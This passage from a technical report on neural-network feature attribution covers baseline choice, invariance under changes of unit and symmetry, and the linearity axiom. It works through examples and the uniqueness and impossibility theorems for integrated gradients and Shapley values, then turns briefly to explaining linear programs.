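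Sturmfels and colleagues also compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the network's output for the correct class fell. Training images, uniform noise and the blurred baseline all did well. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that such a test partly favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. They did not conclude which baseline is best.

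Relying on the data can also cause a failure that the shift test does not detect. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) studied the version of Shapley values that averages the model's output over the training cases that share the known feature values. If no other case shares any value with the one being explained, fixing a single feature leaves only that case in the average. The first feature fixed then receives all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. A shift would not change these shares. Sundararajan and Najmi say that a tiny amount of noise would produce this result in their diabetes data (442 patients, ten features).

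More recent work has not removed the need to choose a baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail" and describes the main responses as averaging over baselines, constructing sets of them or weighting candidates. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report these with the heatmap, and they propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. For the problem of shifts, it is useful to report what the baseline depicts as well as its numerical value.

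### Changes of unit

Encodings can differ in their units as well as their zero points, as temperature scales do. Suppose a model's output is 0.9 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C, the output is 18. Each row below gives the scores after someone converts the data to another scale and adjusts the model to match. In the last column, the baseline is always the freezing point of water, expressed in that row's scale.

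| Encoding | Reading | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Integrated gradients, freezing point as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Kelvin (shift) | 293.15 | 0.9 | 263.8 | 263.8 | 18 |
| Tenths of a degree Celsius (rescaling) | 200 | 0.09 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Degrees Fahrenheit (both) | 68 | 0.5 | 34 | 34 | 18 |

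As with pixel values, a shift leaves the gradient unchanged, and a rescaling leaves gradient times input unchanged. Converting both the input and the baseline from x to cx + d divides the slope by c and multiplies the distance between them by c. Integrated gradients multiplies slope by distance, so c cancels, and d cancels because it is added to both the input and the baseline. If the baseline is fixed at zero, a pure rescaling still leaves the result unchanged, because zero stays at zero, but a change of origin does not.

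Sundararajan and Najmi state this as an axiom, affine scale invariance. Let f₂ be the model for the converted feature, so that f₂ at cxᵢ + d equals f₁ at xᵢ, with the other features unchanged. The axiom requires

a(f₁, x, x′) = a(f₂, x with xᵢ replaced by cxᵢ + d, x′ with x′ᵢ replaced by cx′ᵢ + d).

They explain that, under the axiom, a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution. Their printed condition swaps the two functions, but their example makes it clear that they mean a temperature should receive the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

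The affine scale invariance axiom applies the same conversion to the baseline and the input, whereas the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues let each method's own rule set the baseline. Integrated gradients therefore satisfies the axiom but can still fail the shift test. Someone who considers the baseline part of the question will prefer the axiom. The shift test is more informative about software with a default baseline, because it tests the formula and the default together.

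It is debatable whether the gradient's dependence on units is a defect. A slope of 0.9 per degree Celsius and a slope of 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit express the same fact. The dependence becomes a problem when someone ranks features by their slopes. Recording a temperature in tenths of a degree divides its slope by ten and can drop it below humidity in the ranking, although neither the weather nor the model has changed. Pixels share a unit, so a common rescaling multiplies all their slopes by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. The features of a medical record rarely share a unit, and neither do the hours, kilos and prices in a linear program, so their rankings can depend on the units chosen.

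A nonlinear recoding of an input can change the scores from integrated gradients, and no choice of baseline can fix this. For the model x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. If x₁ is a length and we store its square, z₁, instead, the model becomes √z₁ · x₂. The baseline and the input are still (0, 0) and (1, 1) and represent the same physical states, but the scores become 1/3 and 2/3. The fault lies in the method, which follows a straight path from the baseline to the input. A straight line in the new encoding is a curve in the old one, so the method averages the slopes over different intermediate points. Shapley values with the same baseline stay at 1/2 each, because they use only the model's outputs when each input is at either its baseline or its actual value, and a one-to-one recoding of single features does not change those outputs.

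### Models with symmetries

The tests so far involve changing the encoding and adjusting the model to compensate. Some networks need no adjustment because they are built so that their output stays the same when a picture moves sideways or when the points of a three-dimensional scan are reordered. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, ask how an explanation of such a network should behave under these transformations.

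The answer depends on the kind of explanation. A list of the most influential training examples should stay the same, which they call invariance. A heatmap should move with the object, which they call equivariance:

a(f, T(x)) = T(a(f, x)).

If T is a matrix, the gradient at T(x) equals the gradient at x multiplied by the inverse transpose of T. If T only reorders the inputs, its inverse transpose is T itself, so the gradient is reordered in the same way. If T multiplies an input by c, the inverse transpose divides that input's gradient by c, as in the change of unit in the temperature example. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion are guaranteed to be equivariant if T reorders the inputs and leaves the baseline unchanged. When T moves an image sideways, an all-black baseline stays unchanged, but a photograph of a particular object generally does not.

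Crabbé and van der Schaar measured departures from the ideal by comparing the heatmap of the transformed input with the transformed heatmap of the original input. They computed the cosine similarity of the two heatmaps, which is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other, and averaged it over all the symmetries. They scored 433 molecules, 1,000 electrocardiograms, 1,000 point clouds and 500 examples from each of their other datasets, which include film reviews and pictures of clothing. Molecules and point clouds have too many possible reorderings to try them all, so the averages for these use 50 sampled reorderings per example.

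Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which both rely on randomly drawn baselines, consistently scored below 1. On one picture of a T-shirt, Gradient Shap produced a different heatmap after the picture was moved, although the network assigned exactly the same probability to its answer. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that an invariant baseline is crucial. Kim, Lee and colleagues do not need an invariant baseline because they transform the baseline together with the input. They prove that their variant of integrated gradients is equivariant under reflections and rotations by multiples of 90°. Their approach moves the baseline, as affine scale invariance does, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar hold it fixed, as in the shift test.

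The results are harder to interpret when a model is only approximately symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked image networks during training and found that the predictions remained almost invariant while the equivariance of the gradients broke down. The gradients may still describe those networks accurately, because functions with nearly equal outputs can have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. A changed heatmap may therefore accurately reflect a changed slope. The shift construction does not have this ambiguity, because the predictions and the slopes match exactly.

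### Rescaled weights

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Bum Jun Kim (2026) changes how the network's weights are written and leaves the input alone. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, components called attention heads compare pieces of text using the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by c and the key matrix by 1/c leaves this product unchanged, so every output of the network also stays the same. But the slope of the model's error with respect to the query weights becomes c times smaller, and the slope with respect to the key weights becomes c times larger.

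Engineers use such slopes to decide which heads to remove when making a model smaller. Kim rescaled the heads of trained networks by different factors, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and compared the head rankings before and after. In 66 comparisons on language-classification tasks, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. Kim also proves that, if the slopes are not zero and each head can be rescaled separately, some choice of factors will produce any given ranking.

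The rankings affected accuracy after pruning. Kim removed the lowest-ranked 15% of heads from pairs of networks that had made identical predictions. In the most extreme of 14 such comparisons, on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the two rankings disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned network classified 50.92% of the reviews correctly, close to guessing, and the other 94.84%. This gap was not typical. With mild rescaling, the gap was 17.89 percentage points on paraphrase recognition and below one point on the film reviews. The imbalances Kim found in publicly released models were also modest, requiring correction factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

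Kim describes the input shift of Kindermans and colleagues as "an input-side analogue" of this test. Both tests keep the predictions fixed, so any change in the scores comes from the coding. Kim's test is closer to implementation invariance, however, because both networks compute the same function of the same input. The slopes with respect to the input therefore do not change, as Kim points out, and the results are not evidence against input attributions. The objection about baselines does not apply here, because the choice of c does not express a question about the model. A ranking that depends on c therefore cannot be defended in the way that integrated gradients can.

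The remedies resemble those for the input. Multiplying the size of the weights by the size of their slopes cancels c, just as gradient times input cancels a change of unit. Balancing each pair of matrices, by rescaling them to equal size before measuring, corresponds to normalising the data. Removing a head and recording the effect on the output corresponds to occlusion. Each of the three remedies selected the same top heads before and after rescaling in all 66 comparisons. Kim adds that this agreement does not make a selection good, because removing the same heads from both versions of a network after balancing can still harm accuracy.

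## Linearity: what it demands, what it proves and what is said against it

Linearity concerns how the scores of different models at the same input are related, whereas input invariance concerns the scores for one prediction under two encodings of the data. Suppose an insurer sets premiums by averaging the outputs of two models. If the attribution method is linear, the average of the two models' attributions is the attribution for the premium the customer pays.

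Sundararajan and colleagues state the axiom for two networks f₁ and f₂ and a third network that computes a weighted sum of their outputs. For any weights α and β,

a(αf₁ + βf₂, x, x′) = α · a(f₁, x, x′) + β · a(f₂, x, x′).

Doubling a model's output must therefore double every score, and adding two models must add their scores. The models need not be linear, because the axiom restricts only how the scores depend on the model.

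For example, let f₁ = x₁x₂ and f₂ = x₁², with the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, the slopes of f₁ are 2t and t, which average 1 and ½. Integrated gradients multiplies these averages by the distances 1 and 2, so f₁ gets the scores (1, 1). The slopes of f₂ are 2t and 0, so f₂ gets (1, 0). Linearity now settles the scores of 2f₁ − f₂ without any further integration:

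2 · (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 2).

The scores sum to 3, which is the value of 2x₁x₂ − x₁² at (1, 2). Integrating the combined model's slopes directly gives the same scores.

The equation uses one baseline for all three models. If each model has its own baseline, chosen to make that model's output near zero, the scores may not add up.

Linearity also requires that the method can score each part of the sum. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that integrated gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), because the partial derivatives do not exist along the straight path between the two points. The same is true of min(x₁, x₂). Yet the two functions add up to x₁ + x₂, for which integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1. The paper's version of the axiom therefore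 applies only when the method can score both parts.

### Methods that keep linearity and methods that break it

A method is linear if it only differentiates the model, subtracts one output from another, averages, or multiplies by numbers that are the same for every model. Five of the methods from the start of the report do nothing else. For the example, with zero as the baseline where they need one, they give these scores:

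| Method | x₁x₂ | x₁² | 2x₁x₂ − x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

In every row, the last pair is twice the first pair minus the second. The methods give different scores but all satisfy the axiom, so linearity alone does little to determine what a contribution is. A method that assigned zero to every input of every model would also satisfy it.

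LIME is a less obvious case. It switches random subsets of the inputs off, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of the fitted model are the scores. Let each row of a matrix Z mark with ones and zeros which inputs were on in one sample, let W hold the weights that LIME gives to the samples, and let y be the list of outputs. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients with a strength λ, gives

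scores = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀW y.

The factor multiplying y is the same for every model if the samples, their weights and λ stay fixed. The outputs of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' outputs, so LIME's scores for the combined model are the same weighted sum of its scores for the individual models. If LIME draws new samples for each model, this equality holds only approximately.

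However, many users want a short explanation, so they let LIME keep only a few inputs. This breaks linearity because the choice of inputs depends on the model. For example, suppose LIME explains 3x₁ + 2x₂ and −3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1) by fitting each without a penalty on all four on/off combinations, then keeping only the input with the largest coefficient in absolute value. The scores are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which sum to (0, 0). But the sum of the two models is 4x₂, and its scores are (0, 4), so the only input the combined model depends on is missing from both separate explanations.

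Taking absolute values also breaks the axiom. The models x and −x each have an absolute slope of 1, so their scores add up to 2, but the sum of the models is zero everywhere and so has a score of 0. Absolute gradients would have satisfied the axiom in the example with x₁x₂ and x₁² because no slope there is negative. Absolute values are reasonable if the user wants to know how strongly a pixel affects the output regardless of direction, but the user can then no longer work out a combined model's scores from those of its parts.

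Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for convolutional networks. It multiplies each feature map of a late layer (a grid of activations) by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the results, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. Suppose the layer has a single feature map, with the value 2 at some position, and the average slopes of two class scores are 3 and −4. The heatmaps show 6 and 0 there, since the ReLU turns −8 into 0. The sum of the two scores has the slope −1, so its heatmap also shows 0, whereas linearity requires 6. Without the ReLU, the values would be 6, −8 and −2, as linearity requires.

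Here are the verdicts for these methods and a few others:

| Method | Linearity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, sign kept | Keeps | The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes |
| Gradient times input | Keeps | Every model's slopes get the same multipliers |
| Integrated gradients, fixed baseline | Keeps | The line does not depend on the model |
| Occlusion, fixed replacement value | Keeps | Each score is a difference of two outputs |
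| Shapley values, fixed reference | Keeps | Each score is a weighted sum of such differences |
| LIME, fixed samples and ridge regression | Keeps | Each score is a fixed weighted sum of outputs |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), plain rule | Keeps, for networks side by side | A last neuron that adds their outputs hands each network its own share |
| Gradient, absolute value | Breaks | Opposite slopes cancel but their sizes do not |
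| VarGrad (variance of the slope over noisy copies) | Breaks | Doubling the model quadruples the variance |
| Guided integrated gradients | Breaks | The model's own slopes steer the path |
| Grad-CAM | Breaks | The final ReLU discards negative values |
| LIME with feature selection | Breaks | The selection depends on the model |

In their comparison of methods, Sarpong and Commey say that saliency, Grad-CAM, LIME and guided integrated gradients satisfy linearity. This does not fit the formulas they print. Their formula for Grad-CAM includes the final ReLU, their formula for LIME includes a penalty that usually favours short explanations, and they allow saliency to be either signed or absolute, although only the signed version is linear.

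Display software can break linearity even when the attribution method is linear. If a program rescales each list of integrated gradients scores to add up to 1, the results are (½, ½) for x₁x₂ and (1, 0) for x₁². Linearity would then require the scores for 2x₁x₂ − x₁² to be twice the first list minus the second, which is (0, 1), but the rescaled scores are (⅓, ⅔).

### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers differ on which of the two they attribute. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for outputs between 0 and 1, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention using the probability of one class, and Sarpong and Commey use the logit. All three choices are compatible with linearity, but the attributions differ because the conversion from logits to probabilities is not a weighted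 sum.

Suppose two models give the logits 8x₁ and 2x₂ for the same event, and someone combines the models by averaging their outputs. Averaging the logits gives 4x₁ + x₂, so at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. If they average the probabilities instead, the scores are about 0.25 and 0.19. The first model's probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.88, and averaging halves these increases. The score for x₁ is then only about 1.3 times the score for x₂, rather than four times, because the first model's probability is already close to 1 long before its logit reaches 8.

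An input can affect every logit without affecting any probability. If two classes have the logits x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, raising x₃ raises both equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. At (1, 1, 1), the inputs' scores are (1, 0, 1) for the first logit and (0, 1, 1) for the second. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. By linearity, subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives the scores for this difference, (1, −1, 0), in which x₃ scores 0.

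A user who wants to combine explanations should attribute the quantity that the system adds up. If an ensemble averages probabilities, the user should attribute probabilities, even if logits are more convenient for each model alone.

### From cooperative games to neural networks

The axiom is older than machine learning. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how much a player can expect from a cooperative game, in which each group S of players can earn an amount v(S). He required that the players' shares add up to what all of them earn together, that interchangeable players receive the same share, and that a player who never adds anything (a dummy) receive nothing. He also required additivity: if two games are combined by adding each group's earnings, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

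Additivity makes the solution unique. Sarpong and Commey recount the argument, which starts from simple games. In the game u_T, a group earns 1 if it includes everyone in T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so each gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes the shares in every game.

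The earlier example illustrates this. For 2x₁x₂ − x₁² at (1, 2), with absent inputs set to zero, x₁ alone gives −1, x₂ alone gives 0, and both together give 3. This game is −1 times the game that equals 1 whenever x₁ is present, plus 4 times the game that equals 1 only when both inputs are present. The first part gives x₁ a share of −1, and the second gives each input a share of 2. Adding these shares gives (1, 2), as in the table.

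Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the idea in 1974 to games with a continuum of players, and economists used the result to share costs. Suppose that several customers demand different amounts of a service and f(x) is the cost of supplying them all. The Aumann–Shapley method raises all demands in proportion from zero to their actual levels and charges each customer, per unit, the average marginal cost along the way. This is the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Linearity is appealing in this setting because, if the total cost consists of a labour bill and a materials bill, customers should owe the same whether an accountant splits each bill separately or splits the total.

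In 2004, Eric Friedman worked out the form of every cost-sharing method that satisfies additivity and two other conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted his theorem, and with it the axiom, when they introduced integrated gradients in 2017. They motivated the axiom in only one sentence, saying that attributions should preserve linearity in the network. The axiom is also attractive because it makes strong proofs possible, as their reliance on Friedman's theorem shows.

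### From polynomials to single terms

A polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁³x₂. A linear method's scores for the monomials determine its scores for every polynomial, so linear methods can be compared by their scores for individual monomials.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each input a share of the monomial's value in proportion to its exponent. In x₁³x₂, x₁ gets three quarters and x₂ gets one quarter. The slope in xᵢ at a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input is the slope at the input times t raised to the total exponent minus one. Multiplying the slope at the input by xᵢ gives the exponent of xᵢ times the monomial's value, and integrating over t divides this by the total exponent, which is 4 here.

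Shapley values split the monomial's value equally among the inputs in it, whatever their exponents. Occlusion gives each input the whole value, and gradient times input gives each the value times its exponent. At (1, 2), where x₁³x₂ is 2, the scores are (1.5, 0.5) for integrated gradients, (1, 1) for Shapley values, (2, 2) for occlusion and (6, 2) for gradient times input.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme product, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, to argue for integrated gradients. If both inputs are 2, the value is 2¹⁰¹. They call it naive to give each input half, as Shapley values do. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100 parts out of 101, which matches how many times each input appears as a factor. But either input can reduce the product to zero by itself, so someone who cares about that has a reason to prefer equal shares, and linearity does not determine which split to use.

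Many functions that are not polynomials, such as eˣ, are limits of their Taylor polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that divides each monomial's value among its variables in proportion to their exponents and gives scores for the Taylor polynomials that converge to the scores for the function itself. The printed theorem omits linearity, but their summary of assumptions lists it, and the proof needs it because without it the rule for monomials would not determine the scores for sums of monomials.

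ReLU networks have kinks, where no such series exists, so the researchers replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k, which approaches the ReLU as k grows. The smoothed network's scores approach those of the original as long as the line from baseline to input does not run along the kinks.

### The uniqueness claim of 2017 and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to show that their axioms leave little choice of method. They considered path methods, which travel from the baseline to the input along some path γ and collect slope times distance on the way:

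aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

Integrated gradients is the path method that follows the straight line from the baseline to the example. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" states that path methods are the only ones that satisfy linearity, completeness, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, the second part of sensitivity. It then argues that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two inputs equal scores whenever swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the baseline and the example.

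"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that averages over several paths satisfy the same axioms. For n inputs, Shapley values average over n! paths, each of which switches the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even one such path takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, whereas integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

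Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) cited Friedman for the proposition about path methods and did not prove it themselves. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that his theorem does not apply to networks. Friedman assumes that cost functions start at zero, are smooth and never fall when demand rises, and that cost shares are never negative. But a network's output can fall when an input rises, ReLUs have kinks, and a useful attribution method has to be able to give negative scores.

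The claim is false, even if "path methods" includes averages over paths that never turn back. A path that does turn back gives a counterexample. For the function x₁x₂ on the unit square, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), one such path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The first leg adds nothing because x₁ is zero, the second gives x₁ a score of 1, and the third gives x₂ a score of −1. The scores sum to the correct total of zero, and a method that uses such paths satisfies all four axioms. But paths that never turn back, and averages of them, cannot give either variable a negative score here, because x₁x₂ never falls on the unit square when x₁ or x₂ rises.

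Lundstrom and colleagues note that researchers already use paths with this kind of detour to score hidden neurons, whose activation can rise and then fall as the input moves in a straight line.

The argument about symmetry also had a gap. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that a path preserves symmetry if it is straight whenever two inputs have equal values in both the baseline and the example, even if it bends in all other cases.

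Another uniqueness claim failed for a reason more directly related to linearity. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote the model as the difference between two non-decreasing functions and used linearity to subtract the scores of one from those of the other. They treated both sets of scores as cost shares, to which the older theorems would apply. But cost shares must be nonnegative, and linearity does not guarantee that a non-decreasing function gets nonnegative scores.

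Lundstrom and colleagues repaired these claims by adding the missing condition as an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input receive a negative score if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The detour above violates this. They proved that a method satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over paths that never turn back. The average may weight paths differently, but the weights must not depend on the model.

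The proof uses linearity to extend Friedman's theorem to smooth functions that fall in places. On a bounded region, such a function cannot fall faster than some fixed rate, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it rise everywhere. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets the researchers subtract the linear function's scores. For 2x₁x₂ − x₁² between (0, 0) and (1, 2), adding 2x₁ is enough. Integrated gradients gives (3, 2) for the sum and (2, 0) for 2x₁, which leaves (1, 2) for the original function.

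The theorem still allows Shapley values and many other averages. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list further conditions that single out integrated gradients:

- Among methods that use a single path without turning back, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance, the requirement that units and zero points not affect the scores.
- It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Under proportionality, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each score is proportional to its input.
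- It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity compares two inputs, possibly in different models. If the output is never steeper in one than in the other, its score per unit of change must not be larger. Networks with kinks need a slightly adapted version.

Proportionality is the requirement that excludes Shapley values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), integrated gradients splits the output of 27 in the ratio of the inputs, into 9 and 18, while Shapley values give 10 and 17. The proportional split looks fair if the inputs are sums that two people put into the same investment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning, and they doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey point out that such theorems fix the class of methods in advance.

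These axiomatic characterisations of general attribution methods all assume linearity, so anyone who rejects it can ignore their conclusions. The theorems show how much follows from linearity, but they do not show that an attribution method should have it.

### What linearity and the dummy axiom imply together

Lundstrom and colleagues prove a smaller result that needs neither completeness nor positivity. Under linearity and the dummy axiom, the score of xᵢ can depend on a smooth model only through the model's slope in xᵢ. If two models have the same slope in xᵢ everywhere, their difference does not depend on xᵢ. The dummy axiom then gives xᵢ a score of zero for that difference, so by linearity its scores for the two models are equal.

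The same reasoning applies to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Their difference is zero everywhere, so every input is a dummy for that difference and must get the same score in both networks. A method that satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom for all networks is therefore also implementation invariant.

LRP gives different scores for the twin networks f and g from the start of the report, although they compute the same function. At (3, 1), it gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Suppose a third network computes x₃ + f − g, which equals x₃. If x₃ is 1, LRP assigns 1 to x₃, 1 to f and −1 to g. When these shares are passed back to the inputs, x₁ gets a score of −0.5 and x₂ gets 0.5, although neither can affect the output. This happens because LRP adds up the scores of the parts, as linearity requires, and its scores for f and g don't cancel.

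### Do combined models behave like their parts?

The oldest objection comes from game theory. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa doubted that additivity was as harmless as Shapley's other conditions. People who play two games at once may not play them as they would play each alone. For example, two firms negotiating a patent and a delivery contract together can trade a concession on one for an advantage on the other. A firm's value for the combined game might then differ from the sum of its values for the separate games.

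The objection has little force for a weighted sum of models, because the models do not bargain and f₁ returns the same number whether or not a program later adds f₂ to it. It regains some force when the system does more than add. If a bank adds two risk scores and refuses a loan when the total exceeds a threshold, an input can change the decision even though neither score alone would have exceeded the threshold. Linearity constrains the attributions for the total score but not those for the refusal, because the refusal is not a weighted sum of two separate refusals.

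Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that an additive list of scores is easy to interpret for an additive model but not for one whose inputs interact. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁ + ½x₂ both equal 2 at (1, 2), and Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (1, 1) for each model. Setting x₁ to zero removes all of the product's output but only half of the sum's, and a user who sees only the scores (1, 1) cannot tell which model produced them.

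That loses information, but the loss comes from describing a model with one number per input. Giving up linearity would not add any numbers. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that also score combinations of inputs, such as the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. For pairs, this index gives the product a joint score of 2 and no individual scores, and the sum two individual scores of 1 and no joint score. These scores distinguish the two models and are still linear in the model.

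### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what users can infer from scores that are both complete and linear, such as those from integrated gradients and Shapley values. The proof assumes a class of models rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input can change while the scores stay the same, a condition neural networks easily meet. Suppose a user sees only the scores and must answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour near the input, such as whether raising xᵢ slightly would raise the output. No rule for turning scores into answers is guaranteed, across the whole class, to do better than guessing.

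One input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 for each. But g rises to 1.5 at x = ½ and then falls. At the input, raising x slightly raises f and lowers g. A user who sees a score of 1 and answers "yes" is right about f and wrong about g. A user who answers at random, with any fixed probability of "yes", is also right half the time on average over the two functions.

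This example follows from completeness alone, and linearity extends it to models with more inputs. If we add the same function r(x₂, x₃, …) to both models, a linear method adds the same scores to both lists, so the lists remain identical however complicated r is. A complete but nonlinear method could in principle divide the total differently in the two cases and so give the user a hint.

A method can also answer the question without giving up linearity. The plain gradient is linear and gives 1 for f and −1 for g. The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. A user with access to the model can also evaluate it at 1 and at 1.01, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct checks once it is clear what the user wants to know.

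The theorem is also about the worst case, so it rules out only a guarantee that a positive score means the output is rising. The outputs of trained models may rarely reverse direction between the baseline and the input as g does, and then a positive score would still be a useful, if fallible, sign of a rising output. As Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) summarise it in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, even a large positive score does not establish, under very general assumptions alone, that a feature is important for the prediction.

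### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the usual axioms are too restrictive, because methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom all give scores close to gradient times input. They split a smooth model into a linear part and a remainder. The axioms fix the scores of the linear part as slope times distance from the baseline, so methods can differ only on the remainder. They bound the remainder's scores by L·n·M/2, where n is the number of inputs, M measures how strongly the model curves, and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change.

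If the model is exactly linear, M is zero and all such methods agree. For strongly curved models, the bound allows large differences between them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but M grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original, so the bound becomes useless in that limit.

The assumption about L also excludes integrated gradients. The function 0.001 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) always stays within 0.001 of zero, yet at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores 1 and −1, and a higher frequency would make them larger. For a gently curved model, integrated gradients does stay close to slope times distance, but for the simpler reason that the slopes barely change along the line.

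Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity as "a reasonable property for any attribution method to satisfy" and do not blame it for the restriction. They reject completeness and the dummy axiom instead. Their own construction depends on linearity and starts by choosing scores for functions that are 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. In two dimensions, x₁ gets a score equal to the rectangle's height if it lies within the rectangle's horizontal range. A tall rectangle hardly restricts x₂, so x₁ deserves most of the credit for the point being inside. Likewise, x₂ gets a score equal to the rectangle's width if it lies within the vertical range.

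They then approximate a continuous model on the unit square by a grid of small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's value there. Linearity gives the scores of the approximation, and a continuity condition carries them over to the model as the grid becomes finer. The result is

a₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and a₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy.

Each score is the average output when one input keeps its value and the other ranges over all its possible values. More generally, every linear method that meets the continuity condition is a weighted integral of the model's outputs, where the weights may be negative.

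At the input (1, ½), their formula gives (½, ¼) for x₁x₂ and (1, ⅓) for x₁². For 2x₁x₂ − x₁², it gives (0, ⅙), as linearity requires. The scores do not add up to the outputs, and x₂ scores ⅓ for x₁², which does not depend on x₂. A user who wants irrelevant inputs to score zero would find this a serious drawback of dropping the other axioms.

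## Attribution applied to linear and integer programs

Any attribution method that needs only a function's outputs or gradients can score the entries of A, b and w, which are the inputs to the objective map and the solution map. Steinmann and colleagues used the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and a modified form of occlusion. They left out layer-wise relevance propagation and similar methods because these pass scores backwards through layers, which a linear program does not have.

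They tried the methods on two kinds of linear program and two kinds of integer program. The linear programs are resource optimisation, of which the factory is an example, and maximum flow, where the task is to find how much can travel from a source to a target along edges of limited capacity. The integer programs are the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and the shortest-path problem, where it is to find the route through a graph with the lowest total edge weight. Each problem has at least one case with a single optimal solution and one with several. Resource optimisation and the knapsack problem also have an edge case each, which makes 12 cases in all.

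The usual numerical tests for networks do not carry over to these problems, so the researchers used small ones and judged by hand whether the scores looked reasonable. Their verdicts depend on what they expected to see. We can check those expectations for the objective map, because the slopes of a linear program's optimal value have simple formulas.

### The slopes of the optimal value

Let x be the optimal decision and y the list of shadow prices, one for each constraint. A shadow price is the rate at which the optimal value changes as its constraint's limit is relaxed. *Machines Explaining Linear Programs* treats x ≥ 0 as a separate, implicit constraint, so A and b do not include it.

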